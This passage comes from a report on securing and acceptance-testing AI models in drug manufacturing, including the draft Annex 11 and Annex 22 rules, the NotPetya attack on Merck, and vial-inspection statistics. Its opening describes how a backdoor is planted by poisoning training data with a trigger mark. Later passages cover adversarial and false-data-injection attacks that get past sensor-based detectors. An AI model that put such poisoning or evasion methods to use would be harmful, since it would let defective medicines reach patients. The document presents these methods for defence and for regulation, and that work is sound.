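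Image classifiers can have a similar hidden weakness, called a backdoor. If the training set contains cracked vials with a certain ink mark on the cap, all labelled good, the classifier may learn to accept any vial that has the mark. It rejects unmarked cracked vials as reliably as a classifier without the backdoor, so a test without marked vials does not detect the problem.

Under the draft Annex 22, test results should be reported separately for each subgroup where applicable. This would expose the lactose problem, because the 3-point error would stand out. It would expose the ink mark only if someone had thought to treat the marked samples as a subgroup. A more general safeguard is to have different people prepare and measure the training and test samples, using different equipment, so that one person's mistake or fraud cannot affect both sets.

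### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, with their correct answers, to the training data. Smoothing instead cleans the inputs before the model uses them. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried two smoothing methods. One rounds each sensor value to a fixed set of levels, and the other passes the values through an autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct clean data from noisy data. The table gives the accuracy of one of their three networks. Small changes alter a sensor's value by at most 3% of its standard deviation, and large ones by at most 30%.

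| Defence | No attack | Small change, full knowledge of model | Small change, only inputs and outputs known | Large change, full knowledge of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 47% | 52% | 29% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | 77% | 77% | 73% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 75% | 75% | 66% |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 82% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Adversarial training and rounding to 256 levels | 89% | 79% | 70% | 42% |

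Adversarial training alone protects very well against attacks, but without an attack the network makes more than twice as many mistakes, with 13 more wrong diagnoses in every 100. It improves average accuracy only if more than about 30% of the inputs are attacked, since 90 − 0.30 × 43 ≈ 77. For the combined defence in the last row, the threshold is about 3%. Few plants would accept 13 more errors in every 100 diagnoses to guard against attacks that may never happen. However, average accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and a single attack that releases a dangerous batch could matter more than many false alarms.

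The loss of accuracy depends on how many kinds of attack the training covers. When the team trained the same network against changes of only one size, the network kept its 90% accuracy but gained little protection against changes of other sizes. *One-Variable Attack* reports that adversarial training improved accuracy, though the attack was much narrower.

A defence can also give false confidence. The same benchmark included defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. The second network was 85% accurate against one attack that used full knowledge of the model, but 46% accurate against the attack that used only inputs and outputs, lower than the undefended model. A supplier's claim that its model resists attack therefore means little without a list of the attacks the supplier tested.

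Smoothing can also make attacks harder to detect. In *Fault Tolerance vs. Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, masking small faults made a control system more stable but significantly reduced the share of attacks that a detector found. Smoothing a spectrum would probably do little against changes shaped like real peaks, since a filter that removed them would remove real peaks too.

Redundant sensors make an attack harder because the attacker has to make several readings agree. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018) trained models on the Tennessee Eastman process to predict each of five critical readings, such as reactor pressure, from the plant's other sensors and control settings. An alarm went off when a reading differed from its prediction by more than a threshold. Attackers could still do damage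 by altering several sensors' readings so that they agreed. Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear models did, but were often more vulnerable to these attacks.

The team then tightened the thresholds on the sensors where an attack could do the most harm and loosened them where it could do the least. This considerably reduced the damage without increasing the total number of false alarms. That total was already high, however, with a target of one hour between false alarms, or at least 24 a day on a line that runs continuously.

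*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) proves limits on both false alarms and missed attacks for a detector that compares each reading with the ones just before it. The guarantees apply to intermittent attacks and to changes above a certain size, so they may not cover an attacker who shifts a reading slightly and continuously.

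After an alarm, the plant still has to work out which sensor is wrong. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) estimates this from the pattern of alarms and switches off the suspect sensor. If the answer is unclear, it disturbs the system slightly to see which sensor's readings disagree. The method clearly outperformed older ones at balancing a pole on a moving cart, especially during long attacks. A drug plant would have less freedom to disturb its process, because it has to stay within approved limits. It would also need enough sensors to keep running without one. Two probes that send their data through the same computer do not provide independent protection.

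A mass-balance check compares a model's output with the amount of material that went in and came out. If the feeders supplied 10 kg of drug and 90 kg of other powders, an average reading of 9% drug means that something is wrong. The main drawback is that the threshold can't be very tight. Vertex's weighing and near-infrared results agreed only to within 2%, so an alarm set much below that might go off during normal production. With a threshold near 2%, a 1-point manipulation would pass unnoticed, so the check is better suited to catching large errors.

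Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. For every calibration and background file, software can store a hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Calculating hashes costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Most of the expense is staff time for keeping the records and investigating mismatches, and public figures for this are hard to find. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was stored, so it can't reveal errors that were already in the data, such as a sample the analyst weighed incorrectly.

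### Simpler ways to do harm

Anyone who can edit a spectrum can often also edit the final result, swap the sample or damage the equipment. The chemists at Able Laboratories falsified results without needing to know any model coefficients. Some of the most effective attacks in these experiments also assume an attacker with complete knowledge of the plant and its alarms, who would have many other options. The objection that attackers don't need adversarial inputs is largely right for an insider who wants one batch to pass. A company that still lets staff overwrite test results should fix that before it works on defences against adversarial inputs.

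The objection is weaker when the attacker wants to stay hidden. Reviewers check whether anyone changed a result and whether it follows from the raw data. Results from a poisoned calibration pass both checks, because the software correctly applies a model that is wrong. The error also affects every later batch, even after the person responsible has left. A supplier can't edit the plant's results, so its simplest attack is to supply adulterated material that passes the test. The heparin case shows that this can work without tampering with a computer.

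Independent reference tests, comparisons between sensors, and hashes of important files are therefore the best place to start. They also catch badly set balances, dirty probes and accidentally overwritten files, so they are worthwhile even if nobody ever attacks the plant. Adversarial training is much harder to justify if it lowers accuracy by anything like 13 points, at least until someone demonstrates a realistic attack on a factory model.

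## Securing the factory systems that models depend on

Hashes, spare sensors and reference tests all rely on factory equipment, and an attacker who controls that equipment may be able to do harm without touching the model. This equipment is known as operational technology, and it includes the computers, controllers, sensors and networks that run physical machinery. Accidents matter too, because a failed disk can leave a production line without its model just as a ransomware infection can.

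### From the sensor to the reject gate

On a continuous tablet line, a near-infrared probe might scan the blend just before the press so that a model can estimate the drug content every 10 seconds. If an estimate falls outside 95 to 105%, a gate after the press diverts the affected tablets to waste.

The probe sends each spectrum to a controller, a rugged computer that also runs the feeders and the gate. The plant network carries the spectrum to the data historian, a database of time-stamped readings from the whole site. The model server fetches the spectrum from the historian, calculates the estimate and sends it to the operator's screen and the controller, which moves the gate.

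| Step | If it stops working | If someone alters it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model has no spectrum | The estimate is plausible but wrong | An independent measurement, such as feeder weights |
| Controller | Feeders and gate stop responding | Feeders add the wrong amount of drug | Few people with programming rights; regular comparison with the approved program |
| Network | Estimates arrive late or never | The gate acts on false estimates | Separate network segments; messages that prove their origin |
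| Historian | The model has no input, and the batch record has gaps | The model works on false data | Read-only access for most users; backups |
| Model server | Estimates stop | Every estimate may be wrong | Hash checks; a standby server |
| Operator's screen | The operator misses alarms | The screen looks normal while bad tablets pass | An alarm light wired to the controller |
| Reject gate | The gate stays where it was | Bad tablets join the good ones | A spring that moves the gate to "reject" without power; a position sensor |

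A stopped device is usually obvious, but it can still cause the loss of a batch. If the data historian loses its data, the quality unit can't complete its review of the production records, even if every tablet is good. Small alterations are harder to notice. If powder takes 60 seconds to travel from the probe to the gate and someone sets one clock a minute wrong, the gate diverts good tablets and lets bad ones through, even though every estimate was correct.

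### The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

The main government advice on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with its Australian counterpart, other US agencies, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure in general. In it, "safety" means physical safety around equipment, so drug companies have to add product quality to the analysis themselves.

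The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, its secure development and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI suits the particular use, and manage the data and the vendors involved.
3. Establish governance, and test the system before and during use.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies also list ten risks. Four concern the model and its data: manipulation, poor training data, drift, and decisions that nobody can explain. Two concern operators, who may tire of false alarms or lose the skill to run equipment by hand. The other four are difficulty meeting regulations, poor fit with older equipment, added complexity, and unreliability, including fabricated answers from language models. Under data quality, the agencies warn that a central store of operating data also helps attackers plan. A historian that feeds a model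 is such a store, and in some of the most damaging simulated attacks on process plants, the attacker was assumed to have this kind of knowledge.

CISA and its partners say that people remain responsible for safety and that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They would limit active control by AI without a person involved, but they accept safety thresholds and readings from other sensors as points where a person can step in. Without that allowance, a literal reading of the limit would rule out a vial-inspection model, because nobody can approve a decision every 0.2 seconds. On a fast line, human responsibility therefore mostly means setting the limits in advance and answering the alarms.

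The agencies prefer that the factory network push data out to the AI system, with no standing connection back in. Some companies enforce this with a data diode, a device that physically passes signals in only one direction. A one-way connection suits a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, since a person can read the prediction outside the factory network. It can't work for the tablet model, because the estimate has to return to the gate. The plant would need to keep that model's server inside the factory network and send only copies of its results to the business network.

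The agencies also want companies to define the performance level below which a process reverts to ordinary automation or manual control, and to put AI failures in their incident response plans.

### Security duties in the draft Annex 11

Drug makers in Europe may soon have more specific duties, because the draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, on computerised systems, has a detailed chapter on security and stricter rules on access.

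Every user would need a personal account, and shared accounts would be read-only. People who do GMP work could not also be system administrators. This would stop an analyst who wants a batch to pass from replacing the model file, although a colluding administrator could still replace it. Remote users of critical systems would need both a password and a second proof of identity.

The draft requires companies to divide their networks into segments, with firewalls that allow only necessary traffic. Companies must also review the firewall rules periodically, because staff open ports for temporary jobs and forget to close them.

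Patching is harder because PIC/S wants companies to install security patches promptly, in critical cases perhaps immediately, but also to control every change and revalidate after significant ones. A patch that updates a mathematical library could slightly change a model's output. A sensible compromise is to install the patch on a copy of the server, run stored spectra through the model there and compare its outputs with the old ones. Under the draft, a company that can't patch a system should isolate it from networks and the internet where relevant.

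Backups must be physically distant from the original data and on a different logical network, so that the same malware can't destroy both. During validation and after any change to the backup process, companies must test that they can restore the data. A model's backup should also include the software and settings, since a parameter file can't be used without the program that reads it.

For critical systems that can be reached from the internet, the draft also requires regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. *Annex 11 Draft*, an early commentary, predicts that these tests will be expensive. Testing only these systems keeps the cost down, but an attacker can still enter through an unimportant office computer and move from there to the model server.

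### Detecting a changed model file

The PIC/S draft Annex 22 would require "effective measures" to detect any unauthorised change to a tested model. The obvious measure is a cryptographic hash. The common SHA-256 algorithm turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file changes about half of the code's bits, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same code.

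If someone changes b₀ from 30 to 32 in the three-wavelength model described earlier, every estimate rises by 2 percentage points, so a blend at 93.5% reads 95.5% and passes. The file has the same name and size as before, but its hash is different. To detect such changes, the company calculates the hash of the file that passed the acceptance test and stores that hash on a separate system. The server recalculates the hash whenever it loads the model and at regular intervals, such as every hour. If the hashes differ, the server raises an alarm and stops sending estimates.

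An attacker who can edit both the model and its stored hash can make them match and pass the check. A digital signature prevents this if the company creates it with a secret key kept off the network, because the server can verify the signature but can't produce a new one. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it. The rejection threshold, stored background and pre-processing settings are often in other files, so each of those needs a hash too. Checking the hash also won't detect changes to the copy of the model already running in memory, or show that the server has loaded the wrong approved model, such as the one for 20 mg tablets during a run of 10 mg tablets.

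Stored test inputs cover some of these gaps. Because the draft Annex 22 requires repeatable outputs, the company can send the same 50 spectra through the whole system each morning and expect the same 50 answers, apart from tiny rounding differences on new hardware. This test would expose a changed threshold or background file. It would miss a backdoor that none of the 50 spectra triggers, but a hash recorded after the test would catch a backdoor added later. Hashes are much less useful for an adaptive model, because its parameters change even without tampering.

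### NotPetya at Merck

The best-documented cyberattack on a drug manufacturer did not involve a model. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through the network of Merck & Co., which was connected to M.E. Doc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), attackers had broken into M.E. Doc's developer before mid-April and hidden backdoors in its updates. Merck's server in Ukraine checked for updates and installed them automatically.

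NotPetya encrypted data and demanded a ransom, but most victims could not recover their files. It infected about 10,000 Merck machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. No one could have disconnected machines that fast, so only barriers already in place could have contained it. Prompt patching would have helped only in part. NotPetya exploited Windows flaws that Microsoft had fixed in March, but it also spread with stolen passwords and had first arrived in a software update.

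The 2017 cyberattack on Merck disrupted its manufacturing, research and sales worldwide. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Merck & Co. Updates Impact on Manufacturing from Network Cyberattack* (2017) reports that a month later Merck had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the step that turns drug substance into finished doses. It had not yet resumed bulk production of active ingredients. All sites were running again by the time Merck published its *2017 Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to US investors. Merck's outside manufacturers were unaffected, and the company kept shipping products, although it could not fill some orders in certain markets.

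The clearest effect on supply was a shortage of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against human papillomavirus. Merck could not meet higher-than-expected demand, partly because of the shutdown. It covered at least part of the shortage by borrowing doses from the paediatric vaccine stockpile of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Merck (2017) reported that this borrowing reduced third-quarter sales by about $240 million. The company returned some doses that year and the rest in 2018. Its filings do not separate the effect of the attack from that of the extra demand.

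Merck estimated that the cyberattack reduced its 2017 sales by about $260 million and added $285 million in manufacturing and clean-up costs, net of about $45 million in insurance payments. It later reported another $150 million in lost sales for 2018, bringing the total to almost $700 million. In its insurance claim, Merck put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, according to ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*. The claim may include losses that Merck did not attribute to the attack in its filings.

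Insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by governments, and their consultant considered Russia very likely responsible. In May 2023, with about $699 million of cover still in dispute, the court ruled that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on a commercial accounting program.

On a line that depends on a model, an outage like Merck's would mean no estimates and perhaps no records.

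### Attacks on cooling systems in 2026

No company appears to have publicly reported an attack in 2025 or 2026 that halted drug production. Roche confirmed an attack in December 2026, but pharmaphorum's *Roche hit by cyberattack, with hackers seeking ransom* (2026) describes claims of stolen data rather than halted production.

In autumn 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers in several European countries and switched supermarket freezers to heating. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also confirmed cases in the pharmaceutical sector, according to Berliner Zeitung's *BSI warnt*. Deutschlandfunk's *Hacker haben in Frankreich auch Blutspendedienst angegriffen* (2026) reports that intruders set a French blood service's cooling system to more than 100 degrees. A technician noticed quickly, and the service said its products remained safe.

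These attacks required no knowledge of any model. The BSI found that the controllers were reachable from the internet and poorly protected, and in at least one case the attackers reportedly got in through a firm that maintained the equipment remotely. Pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility, but the BSI had no proof. The agency also warned that new patches could not guarantee safety, so operators should keep industrial controllers off the public internet (Rinke, 2026, *BSI warnt vor anhaltenden IT-Schwachstellen in Kühlsystemen*). A vaccine that must stay between 2 and 8°C can spoil if its cold store warms up, even if an inspection model assessed it correctly.

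### Cloud models and supplier updates

M.E. Doc and the remote maintenance firm were both trusted suppliers. When a model runs on a supplier's computers, the manufacturer depends on the supplier even more, because the manufacturer doesn't have the model file and can't calculate its hash.

Suppose a supplier updates a cloud-hosted inspection model overnight without telling anyone, and its sensitivity for cracked vials falls from 95% to 90%, so it misses twice as many. If one vial in 10,000 has a crack, the average number of cracked vials rejected in a batch of 50,000 drops from 4.75 to 4.5, which nobody would notice. Running the model on a fixed set of stored images the next morning would reveal the update if even one score had changed.

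The contract with the vendor should prevent such surprises. Under the draft Annex 11, it would cover audits, reporting of security problems, help during inspections, the customer's chance to test new versions before release, and how the customer keeps control of its data when the contract ends. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors where their models run, what software they contain, whether they work without a constant internet connection, and whether the customer can switch the AI features off.

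A small manufacturer may struggle to get these terms from a large cloud company. The draft still makes the manufacturer fully responsible, although it accepts a thorough assessment in place of an audit. For a critical use, a fixed version of the model on the plant's own server is usually safer. The plant then has to patch and back up that server itself, which some small companies do poorly.

At its June 2026 workshop, EMA asked outside experts whether Annex 22 needs its own rules against tampering and unauthorised access, or whether Annex 11 already covers them. EMA's workshop notice, *Good manufacturing practice*, also includes a question about what happens when guardrails, which check or restrict a model's output, run outside the manufacturer's control. It includes another about how to keep changes visible and audits independent when the supply chain runs through the cloud.

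Together, the drafts cover most tampering with files and accounts, but they leave two gaps. The draft Annex 11 requires audit trails to log what users do manually, so an automatic update might leave no entry. Periodic reviews are supposed to find undocumented changes, but they could take months to do so. The draft Annex 22 requires access controls and audit trails for test data but not for training data, which an attacker could therefore poison more easily. Adding a few sentences to Annex 22 would fix both gaps.

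### When the model server fails during a run

A fallback plan for the tablet line has to work without the model server. Suppose the line makes 100,000 tablets an hour and, as before, powder takes 60 seconds to travel from the probe to the gate. The controller normally receives a new estimate every 10 seconds. If none arrives for 30 seconds, it sounds an alarm and moves the gate to "reject", which takes another 5 seconds. Powder that passed the probe after the last good estimate is still at least 25 seconds from the gate at that point, so no tablets made from unmeasured powder get through. During those 25 seconds, the gate rejects about 700 good tablets.

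The controller must also check that each estimate comes from a new spectrum. Otherwise, a frozen server could keep sending 99.8% indefinitely, and the run would appear to be perfect.

If the server returns after 10 minutes, it checks its hashes and runs the stored spectra before sending estimates again. The gate stays on "reject" for another 60 seconds while the unmeasured powder clears. By then, the line has diverted about 17,400 tablets. In practice, the press mixes powder from slightly different times, so the company would add a margin at both ends of the diversion period.

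Diverting 25,000 tablets every 15 minutes becomes expensive in a long outage, so the plan could let the line go back to laboratory tests. Operators would collect the tablets in separate containers, take a sample every five minutes and hold everything until the results came back. Sampling catches slow changes well, but it has only a 20% chance of coinciding with a disturbance that lasts one minute. The plan should therefore allow this mode only while the feeders' scales still work, because they can detect a short feeding error. The company also has to validate the mode beforehand and record its use as a deviation.

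The line should stop if the scales fail too, or if several systems fail at once, since that may mean an attack. An attack like NotPetya could also take down the laboratory's computers, so the plan should not rely on them. For the same reason, the controller should store the gate's rules locally instead of fetching them over the network. Engineers can test all this by unplugging the model server during a trial run, and repeating the exercise keeps operators in practice.

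Other processes need different plans. A vial line can reject uninspected vials or set them aside for people to inspect, but a long stop may leave open vials exposed. A bioreactor cannot divert its contents or pause, because the cells keep consuming sugar. If its soft sensor fails, the controller can switch to a preset feeding schedule while staff measure the sugar in samples by hand.

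## Acceptance testing before use

A fallback plan protects patients when a model stops working, but a model that misses cracked vials keeps running and raises no alarm. An acceptance test is the company's best chance to find such a model before using it to decide which vials go on sale. PIC/S sets out the test in sections 4 to 8 of the draft Annex 22. The example is again a model that inspects 10 ml clear vials of one product on one filling line.

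### Metrics and limits

Under clause 4.1, the company chooses metrics that suit the intended use. The draft's examples include sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and precision (the share of rejected units that are defective). Under clause 4.2, a process expert sets a limit for each metric, and the company approves the limits before testing starts. This prevents a team from picking the figure that looks best after seeing the results.

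A dangerous model can still have high accuracy. When Mahmood and colleagues tested their tablet classifiers on a new product, the network ResNet-50 was 90% accurate but missed 18 of the 43 chipped tablets. Most of the tablets were good, so a network could score high by accepting them.

Precision, the share of rejected vials that are truly defective, can also mislead because it depends on how common defects are. Suppose a model has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and 1,000 of a million vials (0.1%) are defective. The model rejects 990 of the defective vials and 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 good ones, so its precision is 990 out of 10,980, or about 9%. In a test with equal numbers of good and defective vials, the same model would have a precision of 99%.

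The company loses most of those 9,990 good vials. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide, advises against inspecting rejected vials again, except for unclear cases that the machine has set aside. Some companies have people recheck the rejects, but ECA Academy's *Automated Visual Inspection* warns that the FDA could regard this as "testing-into-compliance". Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the number of good vials rejected to 999, so it is worth setting the specificity limit carefully even though false rejects don't harm patients.

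ISPE (2025) proposes deleting the examples of metrics because inspectors may treat them as a checklist and they don't suit models that predict a quantity. A blend model, for instance, needs a measure of typical error. Adding that example would solve this problem just as well as deleting the others. ISPE also proposes deleting the sentence on the process expert and advance approval, although its replacement text still calls for a full plan before the test. Advance approval is worth keeping because it stops a company from lowering a limit that its model has just missed.

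### Doing at least as well as people

Clause 4.3 requires limits at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. This prevents a company from replacing good inspectors with a cheaper machine that misses more. *The scientific basis for visible particle inspection* applies the same rule to any new inspection device. It also describes a 1940 court case that was dismissed after an experienced inspector, who had reported contaminated ampoules, could not tell them from good ones on the witness stand.

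People detect a given particle only some of the time, and how often depends heavily on its size. Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine* gives figures from John Shabushnig of Pfizer for a 10 ml vial of clear solution. The chance of detection is barely above zero for a particle of 50 micrometres, 40% at 100 and more than 95% at 200. Posset and colleagues treat particles of 150 micrometres or more as reliably detectable, meaning that people find them at least 70% of the time. A company could therefore lower its inspectors' scores, and make them easier for its machine to match, by filling the test with very small particles.

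The Knapp test reduces this problem by counting only the particles that people usually find. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma used it at a French site:

1. The company made a kit in which 10% of the units contained a known particle and the rest were good. Too many defective units would have encouraged the inspectors to reject.
2. Five inspectors each inspected the whole kit ten times, which gave every unit a detection rate out of 50.
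3. Units with a detection rate of at least 70% formed the "reject zone". The average rate in this zone was the human score.
4. The machine inspected the kit 50 times. To pass, its average for the same reject-zone units had to equal or exceed the human score.

Suppose people reject three defective units 96%, 80% and 40% of the time. The third is outside the reject zone, so the human score is (96 + 80)/2 = 88%. A machine with rates of 100%, 78% and 90% scores (100 + 78)/2 = 89% and passes.

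An average can hide a complete failure on one kind of defect. If the reject zone has 80 units and the human score is 88%, a machine that detects each of 75 units 95% of the time and never detects the other five still scores 89%. Those five might be the only units in the test kit with steel particles. Posset and colleagues recommend comparing human inspectors and the machine separately for each category of defect, which would reveal such a failure.

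According to A3P, LEO Pharma calculates how many runs it needs by dividing a constant by the number of units in the reject zone. The constant comes from published tables and depends on the expected scores. When both scores are 88%, it is 914, so 80 units need 12 runs and 30 units need 31. More runs give a better estimate of how reliably the machine finds the particles in those units, but they don't show how it would do on different particles, so the Knapp test can't replace a large and varied set of defects.

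### When nobody measured the human baseline

Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online that clause 4.3 requires companies to measure how well people do the job today. Many companies haven't done this. Vial inspectors take regular qualification tests, but few companies know how often their staff grade deviations correctly. Past grades can't be used to measure this, because treating them as the correct answers would make the staff 100% accurate by definition.

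The company can still measure the baseline while the old process is running. It could have several reviewers independently grade 200 old deviation reports, then compare their grades with those of an expert panel. For vials, it can run the Knapp test with its current inspectors before they move to other jobs.

ISPE argues that AI may change a process too much for a direct comparison, and it wants the rule to apply only where comparison is possible. This exception is fair for a soft sensor that estimates something nobody measured continuously before. The company then has to base its limit on the harm errors could cause. But the exception should not cover a company that could have measured its inspectors' performance but didn't.

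### How many defective vials the test needs

Clause 5.1 requires test data that include every subgroup and all common and rare variations. Clause 5.2 requires enough data in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence, because with too little data a weak model can pass by luck.

If a model's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it catches all n defective vials in a test is sⁿ. When a model has no misses, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of s that makes this chance less than 5%. The lower bound is therefore

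s = 0.05^(1/n).

If a test includes 299 defective units and none are missed, the lower 95% confidence bound on the detection rate is just above 99%. The technicians in Jambon and colleagues' hospital test found all ten defective vials, but with so few vials the bound is only 74%. The machine in *Intelligent Foreign Particle Inspection Machine for Injection Liquid Examination* missed one of 112 bottles. With that miss included, the lower bound is 95.8%, well below the reported 99.1%.

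| Sensitivity to show | Defective vials needed with no misses | Defective vials needed with one miss | Eight defect types, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 472 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 2,392 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 23,960 |

The figures in the last column apply only if the company tests each type of defect separately. If it spread 299 vials over eight types, each type would have about 37, and a perfect score on one type would show only that sensitivity for that type is at least 92%.

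A test that allows no misses can also reject good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 99.9% has a 74% chance of catching all 299 vials of one type, but only a 9% chance of catching all 2,392 vials of eight types. A company that wants to avoid rejecting such a model needs larger test sets and a plan that allows a few misses.

Clause 4.2 allows different limits for different subgroups, which makes the number of test vials more manageable. Mahler and colleagues class defects as critical, major or minor. A company might require a detection rate of 99.9% for two critical types, such as cracks and missing stoppers, 99% for four major types and 95% for two minor ones. Meeting those limits would take 7,304 defective vials with no misses, compared with 23,960 if all eight types had to reach 99.9%.

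ISPE objects that "full sample space", the draft's term for everything the test data should cover, could mean testing every possible input. In the earlier example with 48 combinations of line, vial size and defect, even a 99% limit for each combination would take 14,352 defective vials. ISPE proposes "the full range of the intended use", including common, rare and edge cases. This wording is clearer and weakens the requirement very little.

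EMA is reviewing which models to exclude. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's group of GMP inspectors, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters might focus more on a model's impact on product quality and patient safety. The same reasoning supports asking for more test data where a miss would do more harm.

### Real, handmade and generated defects

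If one vial in 10,000 has a crack, a company has to search about 60 batches of 50,000 vials to find 299 real examples. Real rejects are also a biased sample, because they exclude any kind of crack that the current inspection always misses.

Clause 5.6 advises against generating test data or labels, for example with generative AI, and requires companies that do so to justify it fully. The draft doesn't make clear whether this covers defects that people make by hand. Posset and colleagues allow simulated defects if the company shows that they match real ones in the properties that matter for inspection, such as size, shape, colour and particle movement.

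van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel*, explain why a Dutch hospital pharmacy made its own defects. Its batches had only 100 to 200 vials, so collecting enough varied rejects would have taken too long, and commercial kits were expensive. Staff chipped glass from the tips of pipettes, cut rubber from stoppers with a scalpel, and took fibres from paper towels and cleanroom cloths. Experienced inspectors compared the results with defects from production, and the team remade any that did not look or move like the real ones.

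The hospital made this kit to test people. A camera may respond to a difference in brightness that people ignore, so a company that tests a model should also compare real and handmade defects in the camera's own images, and report the model's results for each separately. If a model catches all 250 handmade cracks but only 45 of 50 real ones, its combined sensitivity is 98.3%, but its sensitivity to real cracks is only 90%.

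Computer-generated images are cheaper still, and a developer can place a crack at every height and under every kind of lighting. They are useful for training but much weaker as test data. If the generator learned from the same few real cracks as the classifier, hairline cracks may be missing from both the training and test images, and the test would not show whether the classifier can detect them. Generated images also don't test the spinning, the lamp or the lens, where many inspection errors start. The draft's caution about generated images is justified, and ISPE did not object to this clause. However, the final annex should state that companies may use handmade defects that closely match real ones, because otherwise few companies could test rare defects.

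### Labels, cropping and discarded images

Clause 5.3 requires a process that makes the test labels very likely to be correct. If 1% of the vials labelled defective are actually good, a perfect model will appear to miss 1% of defects, and the company can't demonstrate 99.9% sensitivity however many vials it tests.

The draft suggests independent checks by several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. At the Dutch hospital, two qualified people inspected the kit together and agreed on each vial, so one could have influenced the other. Mahmood and colleagues' second pharmacist worked blind, which is better, but the team didn't keep each pharmacist's original labels, so nobody can calculate how often the two disagreed. Once the camera has photographed a doubtful vial, the laboratory can filter the contents and look for particles under a microscope, though this destroys the vial.

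Under clause 5.4, the company specifies any pre-processing in advance and explains why the pre-processing represents real use. Mahmood and colleagues cropped every photograph by hand, and whoever did the cropping could have known which tablets were defective. A factory should test its model with the automatic cropping its production line will use, because a poor crop can cut off a defect.

Clause 5.5 requires a full justification for leaving out any test data. If a test set of 300 defective vials includes 30 with very faint particles, and the model misses 15 of these and nothing else, its sensitivity is 95%. Dropping the 30 vials as "unclear" would raise that to 100%. ISPE would replace "fully justified" with "justified using a risk-based approach". A risk-based justification would be enough for leaving out a picture of an empty conveyor, but a company should have to explain every defective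 vial it excludes.

### Keeping the test vials apart

The most common way to get a falsely high score is probably to let pictures of the same vial into both the training and test data. Suppose a team takes 40 pictures of each of 30 defective vials, then randomly puts 80% of the pictures in the training set and 20% in the test set. Almost every vial ends up in both. The model can then label vial 17 as defective by recognizing a scratch on its glass from the training pictures, without learning what a crack looks like. If the model catches 99% of the defective vials it was trained on but only 85% of new ones on the production line, it will still score 99% on the test.

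The split also makes the test look larger than it is. With no misses in the 240 test pictures, the formula gives a lower bound of 98.8% for sensitivity. But if the team keeps each vial's pictures together, the test set contains only six defective vials, and with no misses the lower bound is 61%.

Clause 6.4 therefore bars the company from using the same physical objects for training and the final test unless the features are independent. Mahmood and colleagues checked their split with software that matches details between photographs. A careful team would also separate vials by glass lot and by the day someone cracked them, since vials from the same lot or day share traces too.

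Other clauses keep the developers away from the test data. If the company splits the test data from a larger pool, clause 6.2 requires that the developers never have access to the test data, that the system logs everyone who does, and that no copies exist elsewhere. Clause 6.5 bars people who have seen the test data from training the model. In a small company where this separation is impossible, such a person may work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

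Clause 6.3 requires a record of how many times the company has used each set of test data. A model with a sensitivity of exactly 99% has about a 5% chance of catching all 299 defective vials. If a team tests ten such models whose errors are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

ISPE accepts the principle of independence but would delete most of the detail because it may be very difficult to apply. Yet ISPE's own proposal for staff keeps the access controls and the ban on copies, and extends the separation to the people who run the test. Some detail is necessary because an inspector can't detect a leaked test set from the excellent score it produces, and has to check the controls instead.

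### Running the test

Clause 7.2 requires an approved plan that contains the intended use, metrics, limits, test data, every step of the test and the method of calculation. Under clause 7.3, the company must investigate and justify any departure from the plan, any failure to meet a limit and any test data it didn't use. For example, if a lamp fails after 1,400 vials, staff can't use only the results from before the failure without investigating and justifying that choice.

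The draft doesn't forbid retesting a model that fails, but once developers have studied the missed vials and retrained the model on them, those vials are training data, and clause 6.1 requires new ones for the test. It makes sense to check the model on validation data before using up an expensive test set.

Clause 7.1 requires the test to show that the model works on new data from the intended use. A model that catches 99.9% of defects in the training data but only 93% in the test data has probably memorised its training examples. If it catches 93% in both, it may be too simple for the task.

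Posset and colleagues suggest an extra check, in which people inspect part of a production batch, such as 5,000 vials, after the machine has inspected it. This check finds only gross failures. If 0.1% of those vials were defective and the machine had 99% sensitivity, it would leave an average of 0.05 defects for people to find. Even a machine with 50% sensitivity would leave none about 8% of the time.

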